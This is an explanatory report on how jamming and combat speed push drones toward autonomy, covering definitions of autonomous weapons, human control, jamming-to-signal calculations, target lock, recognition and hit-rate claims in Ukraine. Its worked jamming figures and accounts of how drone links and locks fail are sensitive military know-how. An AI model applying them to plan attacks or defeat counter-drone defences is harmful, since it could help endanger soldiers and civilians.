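# How jamming and the speed of combat push weapons toward autonomy

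## What is an autonomous weapon, and at what points can a person control it?

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Landmines fit that description, and so do some missile interceptors that armed forces have used for decades. Jamming and the speed of combat are now pushing other weapons, especially small drones, toward autonomy. An enemy jams a receiver by transmitting on the frequencies it uses, so the receiver can no longer read the wanted signal and the link between drone and operator fails. Speed matters because a salvo of missiles leaves very little time for anyone to decide what to shoot at. Both pressures give armed forces a reason to let a weapon finish an attack, or choose its target, with no person involved.

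In this invented example of a common type of attack, an operator in a cellar behind the front is flying an FPV drone, a small, cheap aircraft that she steers using video from its camera, with an explosive charge strapped underneath. She sees a military truck beside a treeline, puts a marker on it and presses a button to lock onto it. Half a kilometre short of the truck, the video breaks up and then cuts out, but the drone flies on. Software on an onboard chip keeps the truck in the centre of the frame and corrects the drone's course when the truck starts to move. About twenty seconds later, the charge explodes against the cab.

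The operator chose the truck and decided to attack it, and the software steered. But for those twenty seconds nobody could call off the attack, and if a family had walked out of the trees, the operator would not have seen them. So whether a person "controlled" this attack depends on which part of it you mean.

### The definition and the dispute over it

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon is based on two functions, selecting a target and engaging it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition doesn't depend on whether the weapon uses artificial intelligence or what shape it takes. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, made the same point in its November 2026 coverage of UN talks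 on these weapons, noting that remote operators make every targeting decision for some military drones and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

The definition's wording has barely changed in a decade. The directive's first edition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists in 2012, had "a human operator" where the current one has "an operator". The current glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" seems to change nothing. Human Rights Watch (2023) also concluded that the new edition preserved the old definition.

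Under this definition, the attack on the truck was not autonomous. The directive has another category, the semi-autonomous weapon system, for weapons that should engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still use terminal guidance, automatic steering over the last stretch of flight.

If the operator instead sends the same drone to a patch of woodland to hit any military truck it finds there, without locking onto a target first, the weapon is autonomous. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. Both attacks use the same airframe, camera and warhead, and perhaps the same chip, but they differ in how much a person decided before the drone began operating on its own.

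Some weapons are harder to classify than these two. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on. The Department still treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen target in view at that moment. The classification therefore depends on how the crew uses the missile as well as how engineers built it. A missile would presumably count as semi-autonomous if its seeker switched on over the one column the crew had seen two minutes earlier, but not if it switched on over a wide valley an hour later. The directive gives no distance or delay beyond which such a missile stops being semi-autonomous.

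Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that this definition is too broad. They call it the "standard view" and count the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch among its adherents. The definition covers landmines, missile interceptors and the anti-radiation missiles that home in on radar signals. Read literally, it even covers a propaganda chatbot that picks people online and "engages" them. The Department avoids part of this problem by exempting mines and cyber capabilities from its directive.

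Other definitions are narrower. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It has since replaced that text. Lundgren and Wood seem right to object that a definition written to exclude whatever a government owns is of little use to anyone else.

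Lundgren and Wood are less convincing on the definition that Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022, which describes an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. They reply that no country could adequately test a weapon that reprograms itself, so the definition would make every autonomous weapon illegal from the start. But in the passage they quote, the ability to change its own rules is something the weapon "may" have, and almost any computer changes its internal states. The definition also covers a weapon able to "identify, select or attack" a target without intervention. Because of the "or", the drone that hit the truck arguably qualifies, which makes this otherwise demanding definition wider than the American one on this point.

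Vincent Boulanin and Neil Davison led a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020). It argues that the core problem is that the weapon's surroundings trigger the strike, so the user does not know or choose its specific target, time or place. The US definition, by contrast, concerns only the target. If an operator locks a drone onto a truck, and the truck drives for twenty seconds and stops outside a clinic, the operator has chosen what the drone hits but not where.

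Governments moved closer to common wording in 2026, when the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on a description that largely follows the American one but adds that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood doubt that this addition narrows the description much, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people on the ground. The vocabulary is no more settled within US policy. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wrote of a "critical gap" in agreement on what the term means. The American definition is still the most practical for reading battlefield reports, because it depends only on whether a person chose the specific target, which an observer can try to establish.

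### Four functions that go by one name

Reports from Ukraine often blur the difference between unmanned and autonomous weapons. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, found that Ukrainian law and policy do not define an autonomous weapon and that Ukrainian forces use "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned". In December 2024, for instance, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Observers called the attack a seminal moment, but people were steering all of the machines by remote control.

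Behind the one word stand at least four functions, and a drone can have any of them without the others.

Navigation without satellites lets a drone reach a place when jamming has blocked its satellite positioning, for example by comparing the ground below its camera with stored images. Such navigation carries out a decision about where to go. If the destination is itself the target, such as a fuel depot at known coordinates, a person chose it before launch.

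Target lock is terminal guidance onto a target that a person has picked on the video feed. The operator in the cellar used it. It also only carries out a person's choice, but it continues after the operator can no longer call off the attack.

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data. Whether it removes a human choice depends on how its output is used. If the software draws a box around a shape, labels it a tank and waits, the operator still decides, although the box influences where she looks and she may eventually stop checking the label. The software makes the selection itself when its output directly steers the weapon. A report that a drone "has AI target recognition" therefore doesn't establish whether a person or the software selects the target.

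In area search, the weapon looks for a set type of target within a set zone and attacks what it finds. People choose the type and the zone, perhaps carefully, but nobody looks at an individual target, such as a particular truck, and decides to destroy it.

Sources group these functions differently. CSIS counts the last-mile approach to a target as "autonomous navigation", so its success rates for navigation at least partly measure how well target lock works. It also found that the systems in use around the end of 2024 typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own, and that people still decided whether to engage. This finding is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and companies, and describes Ukrainian practice at one stage of a fast-changing war.

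Lundgren and Wood argue for sorting weapons this way, function by function, along the steps of an attack that US officers call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They judge it much less troubling for software to track a target that a person has identified than for software to find the target and leave a person to track it. On that view, manual control is weak evidence of human judgment. A pilot who flies by hand toward whatever the software has marked may exercise less judgment than an operator who studied a truck, locked onto it and then lost the video feed.

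### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand divides human involvement into three grades. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only after someone approves that attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks unless someone vetoes the attack. With people out of the loop, no one can approve or veto the attack.

A weapon with a person on the loop is still autonomous under the US definition. The directive calls it an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system," meaning that its operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The operator can do this only if there is time for a warning to reach her, for her to understand it, and for her command to reach the weapon before it strikes.

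People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. CSIS calls Ukrainian practice "human-in-the-loop" but explains that operators can override the autonomous functions, which by itself describes a human on the loop. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That change would move the human from in the loop to on it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but how much that covers depends on which decisions count as critical.

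The shorthand has a more serious weakness for studying jamming because it gives a whole weapon one label, even though the operator's control can change during a single flight. The operator in the cellar was in the loop when she locked onto the truck. If the link had held, she would have been on the loop during the approach, able to pull the drone away. Once she lost the picture, she was out of the loop. All three labels could apply to this one attack of under a minute, though the weapon was semi-autonomous throughout.

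### Advance control and live control

A person can control a weapon at two stages. Advance control consists of the decisions people make before launch or activation about the target, the zone, the time limit, the rules of engagement and the testing of the weapon. Live control is a person's ability to steer, approve or abort while the weapon is operating.

A commander exercises advance control when he allows drones to search only for armoured vehicles, within an area of two kilometres by two kilometres that the inhabitants have left, and sets the drones to shut down after fifteen minutes. An operator exercises live control when she sees a bus pull up next to the target and steers the drone into a field.

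Boulanin and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, with three types of measure. Some limit the weapon's parameters of use, such as target type, duration and area. Others control the environment, for example by keeping civilians out of the zone during the operation. The rest rely on human–machine interaction, where a user supervises the weapon and intervenes. The first two types are mostly advance control and the third is mostly live control, but there are exceptions. A timer that disarms a drone is set in advance, while a remote off switch, which they group with the timer, needs a working link. Soldiers must keep watching a cordon around the zone, although they do not need to communicate with the drone.

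Jamming the control link, which carries commands to a weapon and video back, ends live control but not advance control, because the zone, the timer and the list of permitted targets are already on board. A shortage of time has the same effect. When a salvo arrives within seconds, there is no time for a person to approve each shot, but the decisions a ship's captain made the day before about what the ship's guns may fire at still apply.

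Advance control does suffer indirectly. The commander's decision can become outdated, because a zone that was empty of civilians at launch may have people in it when the drone arrives. A limit on area also works only while the drone can determine its position, so an enemy who jams satellite signals as well can make the limit unreliable. Navigation without satellites helps the drone stay within that limit, though some reports present it as one more step toward killer robots.

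Jamming and speed therefore most affect the control a person has during the attack, and armed forces must decide how much effort to spend on keeping it. The question is when more human control reduces military capability, making the two substitutes, and when it increases capability, making them complements.

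## Why does jamming cut a drone's control link close to the target?

Jamming works only when it reaches a receiver strongly enough to drown out the wanted signal. An attacking FPV drone flies away from its operator's transmitter and toward any jammer protecting the target. As the operator's signal weakens and the jamming strengthens, the link tends to fail near the end of the flight.

### Three signals and their receivers

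"Jamming a drone" can mean disrupting its commands, its video or its satellite navigation. In each case, the jammer has to overpower the signal at the receiver, and the receivers are not all in the same place.

When commands stop reaching the receiver on a drone, the operator can no longer steer it or call off the attack, and the drone does whatever it was programmed to do without a signal. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports that some drones fly on and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. One Ukrainian unit switches its jammer on and off to keep a drone that turns back circling until it runs out of fuel.

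The drone sends video to a receiver at the operator's end, which can be up to 10 km away, according to *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) by Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team. A jammer beside the target is close to the drone's command receiver but far from the operator's video receiver, so it may cut the commands and leave the picture intact. The operator can then watch a bus pull up beside the target but can't steer the drone away from it. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, ranks such a one-way link as the jammer's next-best result after complete silence. If the operator loses only the picture, she can still send commands but can't see what they do.

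Satellite navigation also depends on a receiver on the drone. The signals come from thousands of kilometres up and arrive very weak, so they are easy to jam over a wide area. This often matters little for a cheap FPV drone. The ones Jajcay's team flew had no satellite receiver, and the operator navigated using the video, knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's instructions. Commercial drones depend more on satellite navigation. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), most of them hover or try to return home when they lose the signal, and some crash.

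### Drowning out a signal and faking one

An officer whom Laichter and Moroziuk interviewed compares the drone's signal to a song from a speaker. The crudest way to jam it is to drown it out with a bigger speaker. A subtler way is to play a second rapper at the same speed, so the listener can't separate the voices.

Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one that the receiver accepts as real. The officer's unit used to send drones a fake command to reconnect to their operator. The drones dropped their real connection, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground. Ukraine's Lima system does something similar to navigation signals, at a range of 120 miles, according to the unit that runs it. Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* describes phones in Kyiv that showed their location as Peru while Lima was working.

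Jammers also differ in when they transmit. A constant jammer broadcasts without a break, while a reactive one saves energy by transmitting only when it detects a signal to disrupt (*Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration*, 2025). Crews at the front do much the same by hand. A Ukrainian drone trainer told Gosselin-Malo (*Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, 2025) that jammers can't run day and night because power and people are short. Each side generally works out who is flying before it switches on its jammers, so a skilled pilot who hits on the first attempt may reach the target before the jamming starts.

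### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Engineers compare the two signals using the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S, where J is the power of the jamming and S is the power of the wanted signal, both measured at the receiver. In the simplest case, the waves travel through free space, where nothing blocks or reflects them, and the antennas radiate equally in all directions.

At a distance R from a transmitter, its power has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πR². The drone's antenna collects whatever falls on a small effective area, A. The two signals therefore reach the drone with these strengths:

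S = Pt × A / (4πRt²)

J = Pj × A / (4πRj²)

Pt is the power of the operator's transmitter and Rt is its distance from the drone. Pj is the power of the jammer and Rj is the jammer's distance from the drone. Dividing J by S removes A and 4π:

J/S = (Pj/Pt) × (Rt/Rj)²

The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of course slides, derives the same relation but as the ratio of signal to jamming, and adds a factor for each transmitting antenna. Because the distances are squared, halving the drone's distance to the jammer strengthens the jamming as much as quadrupling the jammer's power.

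Engineers usually express the ratio in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times its base-10 logarithm. A ratio of 10 is 10 dB, 100 is 20 dB and 10,000 is 40 dB. At 0 dB the two signals are equally strong. Many links still work well above 0 dB because the receiver has information about the wanted signal that the jammer lacks, such as the order in which the signal changes frequency.

Assume that the operator transmits with 1 W from 10 km away, that a 10 W jammer stands beside the target, and that the link tolerates 40 dB. The commands fail where

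10,000 = (10/1) × (10,000 m / Rj)²

The squared term must equal 1,000, so 10,000 m / Rj is about 31.6 and Rj is about 316 m. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers that distance in about 13 seconds. (This keeps the operator's distance at 10 km throughout. Correcting for the drone's being slightly nearer to her changes the answer by about 10 m.)

At 1 km from the jammer, the jamming-to-signal ratio is 30 dB and the operator still has full control. At 100 m it is 50 dB, ten times what the link can tolerate. If the operator moves closer, to 5 km from the target, the distance at which the link fails halves to about 158 m. Warrington calls it "burn through" when a transmitter is close enough for its signal to match or exceed the jamming.

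The same formula applies to the video, which the operator receives. The drone and the jammer are both about 10 km from the operator's receiver, so the distances cancel out. If the drone's video transmitter also has 1 W, the ratio is 10 dB, well within the limit of a link that tolerates 40 dB. But the analog video on many FPV drones has no such protection and would probably break up if the jammer covered its frequency and had a clear path to the operator's antenna.

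The 13-second figure depends heavily on the assumed tolerance. The Air Force Academy's exercise uses a link that fails at about 12 dB. If the link in the example tolerated 20 dB instead of 40, it would fail about 2.4 km from the target, more than a minute and a half before impact. A 1,000 W jammer would have the same effect on the original link.

### What the formula leaves out

Terrain is the largest omission. A hill between the operator and the drone weakens the operator's signal but not that of a jammer next to the target. Even flat ground helps the jammer, because waves reflecting off it partly cancel the direct ones. In Warrington's model, which is for antennas a few metres up, received power falls with the fourth power of distance rather than the square. The model still ignores hills and trees. Under the fourth-power rule, with antennas of equal height, the link in the example would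 fail about 1.5 km out. The rule fits a drone flying low over a flat field better than one diving from 100 m.

If the operator's antenna concentrates her power tenfold toward the drone, the failure distance drops from 316 m to about 100 m. A directional antenna helps the jammer in the same way, but someone has to point it at the drone.

The formula also assumes that all the jammer's power falls on the frequency the drone is using. A jammer that spreads its 10 W over a band ten times wider than the link's channel delivers only 1 W in that channel, and again the drone gets to within 100 m. Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* summarises an account by Ihor Shutyi, who commands a Ukrainian electronic warfare company, of how this affected his equipment. In early 2024, jammers on vehicles made Russian FPV drones drop in front of pickup trucks. By spring the drones were using frequencies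 from 750 to 1,050 MHz, and the standard 900 MHz module was no longer enough. By autumn a vehicle needed seven modules of 50 W each, which took more power than a pickup's generator could supply.

None of this applies to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that these made up 70% of the drones the Ukrainian National Guard was using by September 2026.

### Protective bubbles and long-range jamming

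Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, creating protective bubbles with a radius of roughly 200 to 300 m, according to CSIS. Mint gives a figure of several hundred yards for the box-shaped jammers that a Ukrainian brigade builds for its own front-line troops. Milasauskas and Jaškūnas (2024) point out in *FPV drones in Ukraine are changing modern warfare* that the bubbles are small because jamming takes a lot of electrical power and bulky hardware. Both work for a drone manufacturer, so they have a reason to stress the limits of jammers, but the physics supports their explanation.

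The calculated 316 m is close to the CSIS figure of 200 to 300 m, and the same powers and tolerance would give that range if the operator were 6.3 to 9.5 km away. This only weakly supports the CSIS figure, since other plausible inputs give anything from 100 m to several kilometres, but it does show that a modest transmitter can create such a bubble. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 200 to 300 m in 8 to 12 seconds.

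Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that operators often lose the signal shortly before impact because of Russian jamming.

The share of drones that jamming stops is harder to establish. Jajcay recorded that enemy jamming brought down 31% of his team's sorties, and thought the figure would have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flying into areas where jammers were almost certainly running. In the Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried, a Ukrainian officer says jamming suppresses 70% to 95% of the radio-controlled drones his side detects in his sector. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian manufacturer, claims that jamming suppressed about 7,500 of 11,500 detected drones, or 65%. These figures are not directly comparable, because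 Jajcay counted every sortie his team flew, including those that met no jammer, whereas the other two counted only drones that someone had detected. Phantom Defense also sells jammers, although it says it confirms its results from the drones' own video. Jajcay's figure is more useful to an attacker deciding what to put on a drone, but it comes from one team in 2024 and 2025.

Long-range jamming uses large generators and specialised equipment to disrupt a much wider area, and it can break the link before the operator has found anything to attack. CSIS describes a belt of Russian electronic warfare systems 60 km wide along the border, which a drone flying at 150 km/h would need 24 minutes to cross. Russia also has a trailer-mounted system for use against drones controlled through Starlink, the satellite internet service. A Ukrainian drone expert quoted by Euromaidan Press (2026) estimated that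 one system could jam Starlink over 20 square kilometres, a circle about 2.5 km in radius. Drones can sometimes fly around a jammer once its position is known. Laichter and Moroziuk saw maps on which Russian drones began to avoid a Ukrainian unit's position after the unit installed a jammer. The detour lengthened the drones' route and so shortened their reach.

### Losing the link without an enemy jammer

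Many links would fail near the target even if the enemy had no jammers. Radio at these frequencies needs a mostly clear path, and the point where terrain or buildings interrupt it is called the radio horizon. Over 10 km, obstacles matter much more than the curve of the Earth. If a row of trees 15 m high stands between the operator and the truck, close to the truck, the trees block the signal once the drone descends below about 15 m. Jajcay's team sometimes could not attack a target because it was behind a tall building. At other times the operator flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and relied on inertia to carry it there after the signal was lost.

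Descent also makes jamming more effective. As the drone drops behind the trees, the operator's signal weakens just when the jammer's is strongest, so it is hard for the operator to tell whether the trees or the jammer cut the link. Satellite links have a similar weakness, because steep dives and sharp turns can point the drone's antenna away from the satellites, according to HuffPost's report.

Friendly jamming is common too. Jajcay recorded that about 3% of sorties failed because his own side switched on jammers without warning. Infantry carrying portable jammers often activated them when they heard any drone, without checking whose it was. When his team was warned, it could not take off, sometimes for hours. Interference from other drones, friendly or hostile, caused at least another 3% of sorties to fail, since as many as a dozen teams might share a few frequencies.

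Video delay makes live control less useful even while the link holds. CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds, which seem long for a direct analog link and may come from relayed or digital ones. With that delay, a drone flying at 25 metres per second is 50 to 75 metres ahead of the position shown in its video. In the worked example, the last image the operator could act on would show the scene about 15 seconds before impact, or earlier once her reaction time is included.

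### Losing the link early or late

In the attack on the truck, the link failed after the operator had chosen the target, so the operator lost only the chance to call off the attack.

If the link fails several minutes before the final approach, the operator hasn't picked a target yet, so the drone has nothing to lock onto. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a recording in which a Ukrainian drone lost its signal several times early on, and the operator locked onto a target only after about a minute. If the link had failed permanently before then, the automatic part of the attack might never have begun.

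A drone that loses its operator early can turn back or crash, which abandons the mission but preserves human choice. It can also hold its course in case the signal returns. The VGI-9, a Ukrainian targeting system that CSIS studied, has a "cruise control" mode that keeps altitude, speed and direction fixed while the drone crosses a jammed zone. If the target is fixed, a drone can fly on to preset coordinates. Some Ukrainian strike drones have backup navigation for this purpose, as Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) describes.

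None of these options would let the drone find a truck that nobody had located before the link failed. To attack that truck without regaining contact, the drone would have to search for and select a target itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the US definition. A protective bubble of jamming around a target therefore gives an armed force a reason to buy target lock, while long-range jamming is the stronger reason to buy area search, at least against moving targets.

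## How does a drone finish an attack without its operator, and how much does it gain?

Target lock lets an attack continue after the control link fails. Ukrainian officers and manufacturers say this kind of guidance has raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. No one appears to have published a controlled trial, and in one brigade's first combat use of a leading system, about half the strikes succeeded.

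### From the mark to the impact

CSIS describes the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems. The pilot flies to the area by hand and looks for a target on the video, which has an enlarged section in the corner. An indicator shows how badly jamming is disturbing the signal. Once the pilot confirms a target and switches on target lock, the drone flies itself.

From then on, the software keeps a record of what the marked object looks like. In each new video frame, it finds the patch that best matches this record, usually close to where the object was a moment earlier. If the object has drifted left of centre, the autopilot turns the drone left until the object is central again. The drone repeats these steps with each frame because the object may have moved or the wind may have pushed the drone.

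In the system that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target, a truck. One algorithm follows the truck while another flies the drone. A neural network, a program trained on example images, keeps refining the truck's outline. Basic tracking doesn't require the software to identify the object as a truck, so it could also follow a haystack if the pilot marked one.

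While the link holds, the VGI-9's pilot can still adjust the drone's aim, for example toward a tank's thinner armour. If the link fails, the drone carries on without those corrections. Carrying on is a design choice. Blaze, a Latvian interceptor drone, can lock onto a target and intercept it automatically, but it destroys itself if it loses its link, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

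The operator has to lock onto the target before the link fails, and may have only seconds to do it. TFL-1, The Fourth Law's guidance module, takes over for the last 400 to 500 m, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which relays a report by Le Monde. In the earlier example of a 10 W jammer beside the target, the link failed 316 m out. A drone flying at 25 metres per second would give the operator between three and seven seconds between coming within lock-on range and losing the link. DroneXL (2026) describes a newer drone with the same company's guidance that can lock on from 1,000 m, which would allow about 27 seconds. Neither version would help if the link failed 1.5 km out, before the drone came within lock-on range.

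The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who said in the summer of 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than near the targets. Drones then had trouble staying connected from launch, long before their operators could mark a target.

### How a lock fails

A drone's lock can slip from the target to something near it. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 of a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, that locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The cause is unclear, but one plausible explanation is that the software began tracking the debris. A target grows and changes shape on the screen as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating its record of the target. If that record picks up some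 of the debris, the debris may become the best match in the next frame.

Locks are also weak when the target resembles its surroundings. The commander of Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, said that his unit's test drones could lock on but that the target "needed to be highly distinguishable from the background", which he found especially hard in summer. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, which summarizes an article by the technology journalist David Hambling, reports his comments and adds that the software struggled to follow soldiers in woodland. The commander saw more promise in attacking cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

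Even when the lock holds, the drone may not destroy what it hits. Drone operators told CSIS about a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily at its most vulnerable point. A tank hit in the wrong place may still be able to fight, even though the strike would be counted as a success.

### What recognition adds

Automatic target recognition, combined with target lock, lets the operator aim less carefully. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) cites a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who says that his system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he marks a car from two or three kilometres away, the system adjusts its aim to the car.

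This help slightly blurs the line between steering a weapon and selecting its target. Suppose a military truck and an ambulance are parked side by side and the operator's mark falls between them. Software that moves the mark to the nearest vehicle may put it on the ambulance. The operator can correct the mistake if the link is working, but if the link fails just then, the software has in effect selected the target.

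Recognising a target takes a fairly detailed picture, which cheap cameras provide only at short range. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m. This is plausible. A 7 m truck seen side-on from 500 m fills about 0.8 degrees of the view. If a wide-angle camera spreads 120 degrees over 700 pixels, that is about five pixels, too few to tell a truck from a shed. At 100 m the truck is about 23 pixels long. CSIS reports much longer recognition ranges, averaging 1 km in combat and reaching 2 km in ideal conditions. Both accounts could be right if they concern different cameras and targets.

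Fog, rain, snow and darkness reduce what ordinary and infrared cameras can see. The effect of decoys is harder to judge. CSIS says in its summary that AI counters decoys and camouflage, but later lists inflatable tanks and fake artillery positions among the things that confuse both recognition software and people. The second statement is more convincing, because CSIS also found that engineers had to keep retraining their software as the enemy changed its tricks.

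The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that software trained on battlefield images detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in the army's video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The 70% figure is for a system that analyses video for the army, not for the small processor on an FPV drone, and it doesn't include how often the software mistakes something harmless for a target.

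### Searching an area for a target

False alarms matter most in area search, where the software's classification determines what the drone attacks. CSIS studied one product with this function, a kit called ZIR that fits many kinds of strike drone. A user can load a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone, and the drone can then operate without communication. According to CSIS, ZIR's maker is still working toward full autonomy.

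The objects ZIR can identify include infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Identifying a minivan may help a drone avoid it, but doesn't show whether it is carrying soldiers or civilians.

The share of wrong targets depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the zone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the zone contains 10 military trucks and 200 civilian ones, and the software detects 70% of the military trucks but mistakes 5% of the civilian ones for military. It would flag seven military trucks and ten civilian ones. With no civilian trucks in the zone, it would make none of these mistakes. An operator using target lock could reject the ten civilian trucks if she recognised them, but a drone on an area search would attack whichever flagged truck it found first.

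An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a compromise in which the operator guides the drone to the target's area and the drone then searches by itself. He was more worried about a drone that flies 200 km alone, because an error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

Russia may already have used area search in combat. The Institute for the Study of War relays reports from May 2025 of a drone that navigates by terrain, then detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator approving the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. If the description is right, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the US definition. However, it is easier to identify the camera and processor in a wreck than to determine whether a person approved the attack.

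Ukraine made a similar claim that month for a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said it could find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute considered it unclear how autonomous such mothership drones were, because they were still in battlefield testing.

### The hit-rate claims

In March 2025, CSIS reported that autonomous navigation, a term it uses to include target lock, raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews, and CSIS notes that people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them.

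The gain depends heavily on the operator's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have only a 10–15% success rate, but that highly skilled operators reach 30–50%. A rise to 75% is a fivefold improvement from 15%, but less than a twofold one from 40%. CSIS summarizes the gain as making strikes three to four times more likely to succeed.

CSIS adds that a force often needs only one or two of these drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same claim in another form, since a drone that hits 12% of the time needs about eight attempts per hit on average, and one that hits 75% of the time needs between one and two.

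In July 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates had fallen to 30–50% in most FPV units and to as little as 10% for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that AI could raise the rate to about 80%. Reuters' *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems* (2024), as relayed by Euromaidan Press, also included a deputy defence minister's statement that the armed forces were using AI-equipped drones in special operations.

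CSIS's interviewees later reported an achieved rate close to the predicted 80% or so. The 30–50% figure also appears in both sources, but for most units in one and only for highly skilled operators in the other. Officials and companies may have been repeating each other's numbers. If so, their agreement adds little to the evidence.

The Fourth Law has made different claims about TFL-1's performance and cost. Defence Matters reports the company's claim of two to four times as many hits for about 10% more cost, and notes that no independent test data have been published. Litnarovych, writing for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports a company claim of two to five times the mission success for 10–20% more cost.

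Velhan reports that all of the module's first ten test launches hit, including some at targets in a "radio shadow", where the terrain blocks the signal. Ukraine's Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules, and a pilot said roughly half of its first 20 combat strikes succeeded. An engineer quoted in the same article called reliable performance "extremely difficult" to achieve, especially when the target is a soldier on foot and the drone has no advanced optics.

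These samples are small. If exactly ten of the 20 combat strikes succeeded, the underlying success rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 27% to 73% (the 95% confidence interval). That interval includes CSIS's whole range for skilled pilots without the aid and the bottom of its range for drones with it. The test result, ten successes out of ten, is compatible with an underlying rate as low as about 70%. But chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between the test and combat results, so combat was probably harder than the tests.

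Some users and manufacturers were less impressed. Typhoon's commander said his unit had tested AI guidance "a couple of times" with "quite inconclusive" results. He also thought a skilled pilot with a well-adjusted drone could reach 80% without it, far more than CSIS's operators reported for skilled pilots. The manufacturer who complained about FPV cameras had been testing the technology for almost two years. He called it "raw" and its performance on front-line drones mediocre, especially in following moving targets. He said it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Because manufacturers gain from praising their products, his criticism deserves more weight than a company's claim of a fourfold gain.

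The technology also improved during this debate. Hambling wrote that the Lancet's lock problems "now seem to have been solved" and that Russian crews were using the function in about a third of attacks. Oleksii Babenko, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, had said that machine vision was developing more slowly than his company expected, but after several months of front-line trials, Vyriy began fitting TFL-1 to one of its drones.

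### What the hit rates can show

In a controlled trial, the same pilots would attack comparable targets under the same jamming, with the guidance randomly assigned to some of the drones. Observers would define a hit in advance and count every launch. Without such a trial, a high success rate may partly reflect easier targets, better crews or weaker jamming. If units save their AI drones for special operations, the crews may be unusually good or the targets unusually hard.

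Counting every launch, rather than only the attacks where the operator used the guidance, can halve the hit rate. Suppose 100 drones take off, 50 lose their link before anyone can mark a target, and 40 of the other 50 hit. The guidance worked in 80% of the attacks where the operator used it, but only 40% of the launches produced a hit. A manufacturer would naturally quote the first figure, but a brigade needs the second to work out how many drones to order.

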